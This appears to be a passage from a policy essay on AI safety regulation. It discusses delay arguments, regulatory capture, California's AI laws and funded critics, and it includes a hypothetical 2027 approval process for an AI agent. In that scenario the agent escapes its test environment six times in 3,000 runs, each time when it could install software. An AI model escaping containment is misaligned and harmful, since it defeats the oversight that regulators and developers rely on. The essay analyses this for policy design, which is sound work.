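People who oppose safety duties for AI companies make an argument similar to Yedvab's. If a model could help doctors find tumours, patients lose out every month it waits for approval. How much they lose depends on the product and the alternatives, so the argument supports quick reviews rather than no reviews. A company can also lose time by hurrying. OpenAI reportedly kept its tests moving quickly despite employees' warnings about monitoring, and then had to deal with the Hugging Face breach. Better monitoring might not have prevented the breach, but the time OpenAI saved has to be weighed against the time it spent dealing with it.

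Safety duties might also protect large companies from competition. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They oppose policies that restrict who can build powerful AI, because such policies would concentrate it in a few companies, and a failure at one of them could then affect everyone. They would rather strengthen society's defences against misuse and accidents, whoever builds the models.

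This argument is much stronger against exclusive licences than against a charge for research. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour measures that produce evidence about risk, such as reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. But even if the charge were proportional to a company's size, small companies would find it harder to wait for approval. If a small company has enough cash for one year, a three-month review uses up a quarter of it, while a large company can keep selling its existing models. Allowing limited sales during the review would help the small company more than reducing the charge.

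In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) describes another way large companies might benefit. By stressing how dangerous and difficult AI is, their leaders could persuade regulators that only they know how to control it. She calls this a cynical interpretation, and the leaders may believe what they say. Either way, regulators who pay for their own experts or hear from funded critics need the companies' advice less.

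### Whether calls for evidence postpone regulation

Hiscott mainly criticizes the opposite kind of delay, waiting for clear proof of harm before regulating. She argues that this makes little sense when the companies that might be regulated produce much of the evidence. Standard laboratory tests cannot reproduce every situation in which a released model will operate. Companies have also become less open about their results since 2020, and they have a motive not to look for bad news. She compares this with the tobacco industry and quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

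Green's "always" goes too far, because early rules can be badly designed. Some of the first laws on frontier AI defined frontier models by the computing power used to train them, which leaves out the extra computation that can improve a finished model's answers. Legislators who had waited might have chosen a better definition. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose ineffective or unnecessary measures, while those that wait may be too late.

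California adopted an AI safety law a year after its governor called for evidence. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to have safety plans and a way to shut the models down. He said regulation should be based on empirical analysis and asked a group of experts for advice. They reported in June 2025, and that September he signed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

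The veto therefore left California without either law for a year. The delay gave the state time to get expert advice on openness, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which the new law covers, so it was more than an excuse for inaction. But it was already clear that outsiders knew too little about AI companies, and the state could have required incident reports while the experts were working.

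Hiscott's own proposals would also produce evidence. She wants independent research institutes, and rules that make developers register their models, document risky behaviour and monitor what happens after release. She calls these process rules, which govern how a company works, and distinguishes them from substantive rules, which limit what it may produce. In food regulation, requiring a nutrition label is a process rule and banning an ingredient is a substantive one. She argues that process rules are far less burdensome and unlikely to lead to excessive restrictions.

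The dispute over solar geoengineering shows that a process rule, such as a requirement to consult the public, is not always a light burden. If the consultation has no end date and can forbid the work, it can have the same effect as a ban. The burden is light only if the company can complete the process and knows what will count as completion. With that condition, Hiscott's proposals would largely meet the call for evidence by supplying what its supporters say is missing.

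A duty to fund research could also strengthen the case for delay. A developer could announce a five-year programme and ask legislators to wait for the results, as the cigarette companies did with their research council. This could happen even if the research were excellent. Legislators should therefore decide, before they accept the money, which rules will apply while the research continues.

### Six safeguards

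The table shows how six safeguards would limit each kind of delay. Some of the safeguards come from the Canadian hearings and from controls that solar geoengineering researchers already accept.

| Safeguard | Delay of a technology by opponents | Delay of regulation by developers |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | The decision goes ahead even if critics are late | A proposed rule takes effect if the developer's research is late |
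| Spending caps | Critics cannot keep asking for paid studies | Little effect |
| Tests of need and relevance | Critics get money only for evidence that could change the decision | Developers cannot use the fund to pay friendly groups that repeat their case |
| No veto for funded critics | Critics can object but cannot stop the work by themselves | No effect |
| Interim rules | Limited use can continue during the research | Developers gain less by waiting, because some rules already apply |
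| Questions fixed in advance | Critics cannot replace each answered objection with a new one | Developers cannot keep raising the standard of proof |

A deadline is only useful if everyone knows what happens when it passes. Parson quotes a colleague as saying "whoever owns the null hypothesis wins", meaning that when evidence is thin, the side favoured by the default gets its way. A developer can win by holding back data if its product is approved automatically when time runs out, and critics can win by holding back their report if it is refused. So the clock should stop while a developer owes the assessors information, but continue if critics are late.

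Ontario did not limit what a proponent might have to pay, and a federal regulator later divided a fixed sum that was far too small. A cap set as a percentage of the project's cost would avoid both problems. The cap should apply to total funding for each decision, with a small reserve for surprises. The evidence from Ontario that funded critics lengthen hearings is weak, so a cap matters more for making costs predictable than for keeping hearings short.

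Interim rules work best if neither the developer nor its opponents would want to keep them permanently. If they are too weak, the developer has no reason to finish the research, and if they are too strict, opponents have no reason to let it finish. They should also stay in force until the government replaces or repeals them, because a fixed expiry date would reward a developer that could prolong the research past it.

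Fixed questions can become a problem, so a regulator should be able to add one when new evidence appears that nobody could reasonably have had before, such as a break-in by a similar agent. The regulator should also explain how the answer could affect the decision and set a new deadline. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026) makes a related suggestion for solar geoengineering, that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools any decision would need. Opponents of outdoor tests may not accept this, but it links the research to a decision that could go either way.

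Even if critics have no veto, a regulator must still be able to refuse a dangerous product, and critics must be able to go to court if the regulator ignores the law. Otherwise, a developer could buy the right to proceed by funding safety research and critics.

### An example: an AI agent in 2027

Suppose a company has spent $400 million on an AI agent that can use computers for its customers, and wants to release it on June 1, 2027. Under a hypothetical law, a regulator can set conditions on the release and charge the company up to $4 million, or 1 per cent of the development cost. The regulator sets aside $2.8 million for independent assessors, $800,000 for critics and $400,000 as a reserve.

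| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The company applies and pays. Interim rules let up to 2,000 approved customers use the agent, and the company must report serious incidents within 72 hours. |
| March 15 | The regulator publishes the questions and says which answers would change its decision. |
| March 29 | A separate panel divides the money for critics. |
| April 1 | The company gives the assessors the agent and its test records. |
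| May 13 | The assessors and critics publish their reports. |
| June 1 | The regulator decides. |

One question is whether the agent escapes from its test environment in fewer than one run in 1,000. By the calculation used earlier for rare harms, 3,000 runs without an escape would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is this low. The regulator announces that if the agent escapes more often, the company will have to remove whatever ability allowed it to escape.

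Five groups ask the panel for a total of $1.9 million. A rival company gets nothing because it can pay its own costs. A group that wants to study the agent's effects on employment also gets nothing, because the regulator has no power to refuse a release on those grounds. A university security laboratory gets $400,000 and a hospital association $250,000. A group campaigning for a pause in all AI development gets $150,000 to hire a security expert, but no money for its campaign.

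The company hands over its test records nine days late, on April 10. The regulator postpones the reports to May 22 and the decision to June 10. Until then the company can't serve more than 2,000 customers, so its lateness costs it sales. If the laboratory had been late instead, the dates would not have changed.

The assessors find six escapes in 3,000 runs, or two per 1,000. All six happened when the agent could install new software. On June 10 the regulator allows the release without that ability. It uses the $400,000 reserve to pay for a second test once the company has changed the agent, with a deadline of July 10.

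The campaign group asks the regulator to block the whole agent for six months so that researchers can study agents in general. Suppose the delay would cost the public $15 million a month, or $90 million in all, and a serious break-in would cause $1 billion in damage, roughly where California's definition of a catastrophe begins. Even if the study itself cost nothing, it would need at least a 9 per cent chance of preventing such a break-in to justify the delay. The group has no evidence for a figure that high now that the agent cannot install software, so the regulator refuses. The group can still publish its objections.

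The second test is much easier to justify. If a month without software installation costs $3 million, the total cost with the reserve is $3.4 million. The test would justify that cost with only a 0.34 per cent chance of preventing the same damage, which is plausible after six escapes.

The company asks legislators not to pass permanent rules on monitoring agents until it finishes a two-year study. The legislators agree to consider the results if the company publishes them by June 1, 2029, but they keep the 72-hour reporting rule in force for every developer of similar agents. They also pass a monitoring rule that will take effect on that date, even if the study is late, unless they vote to change it.
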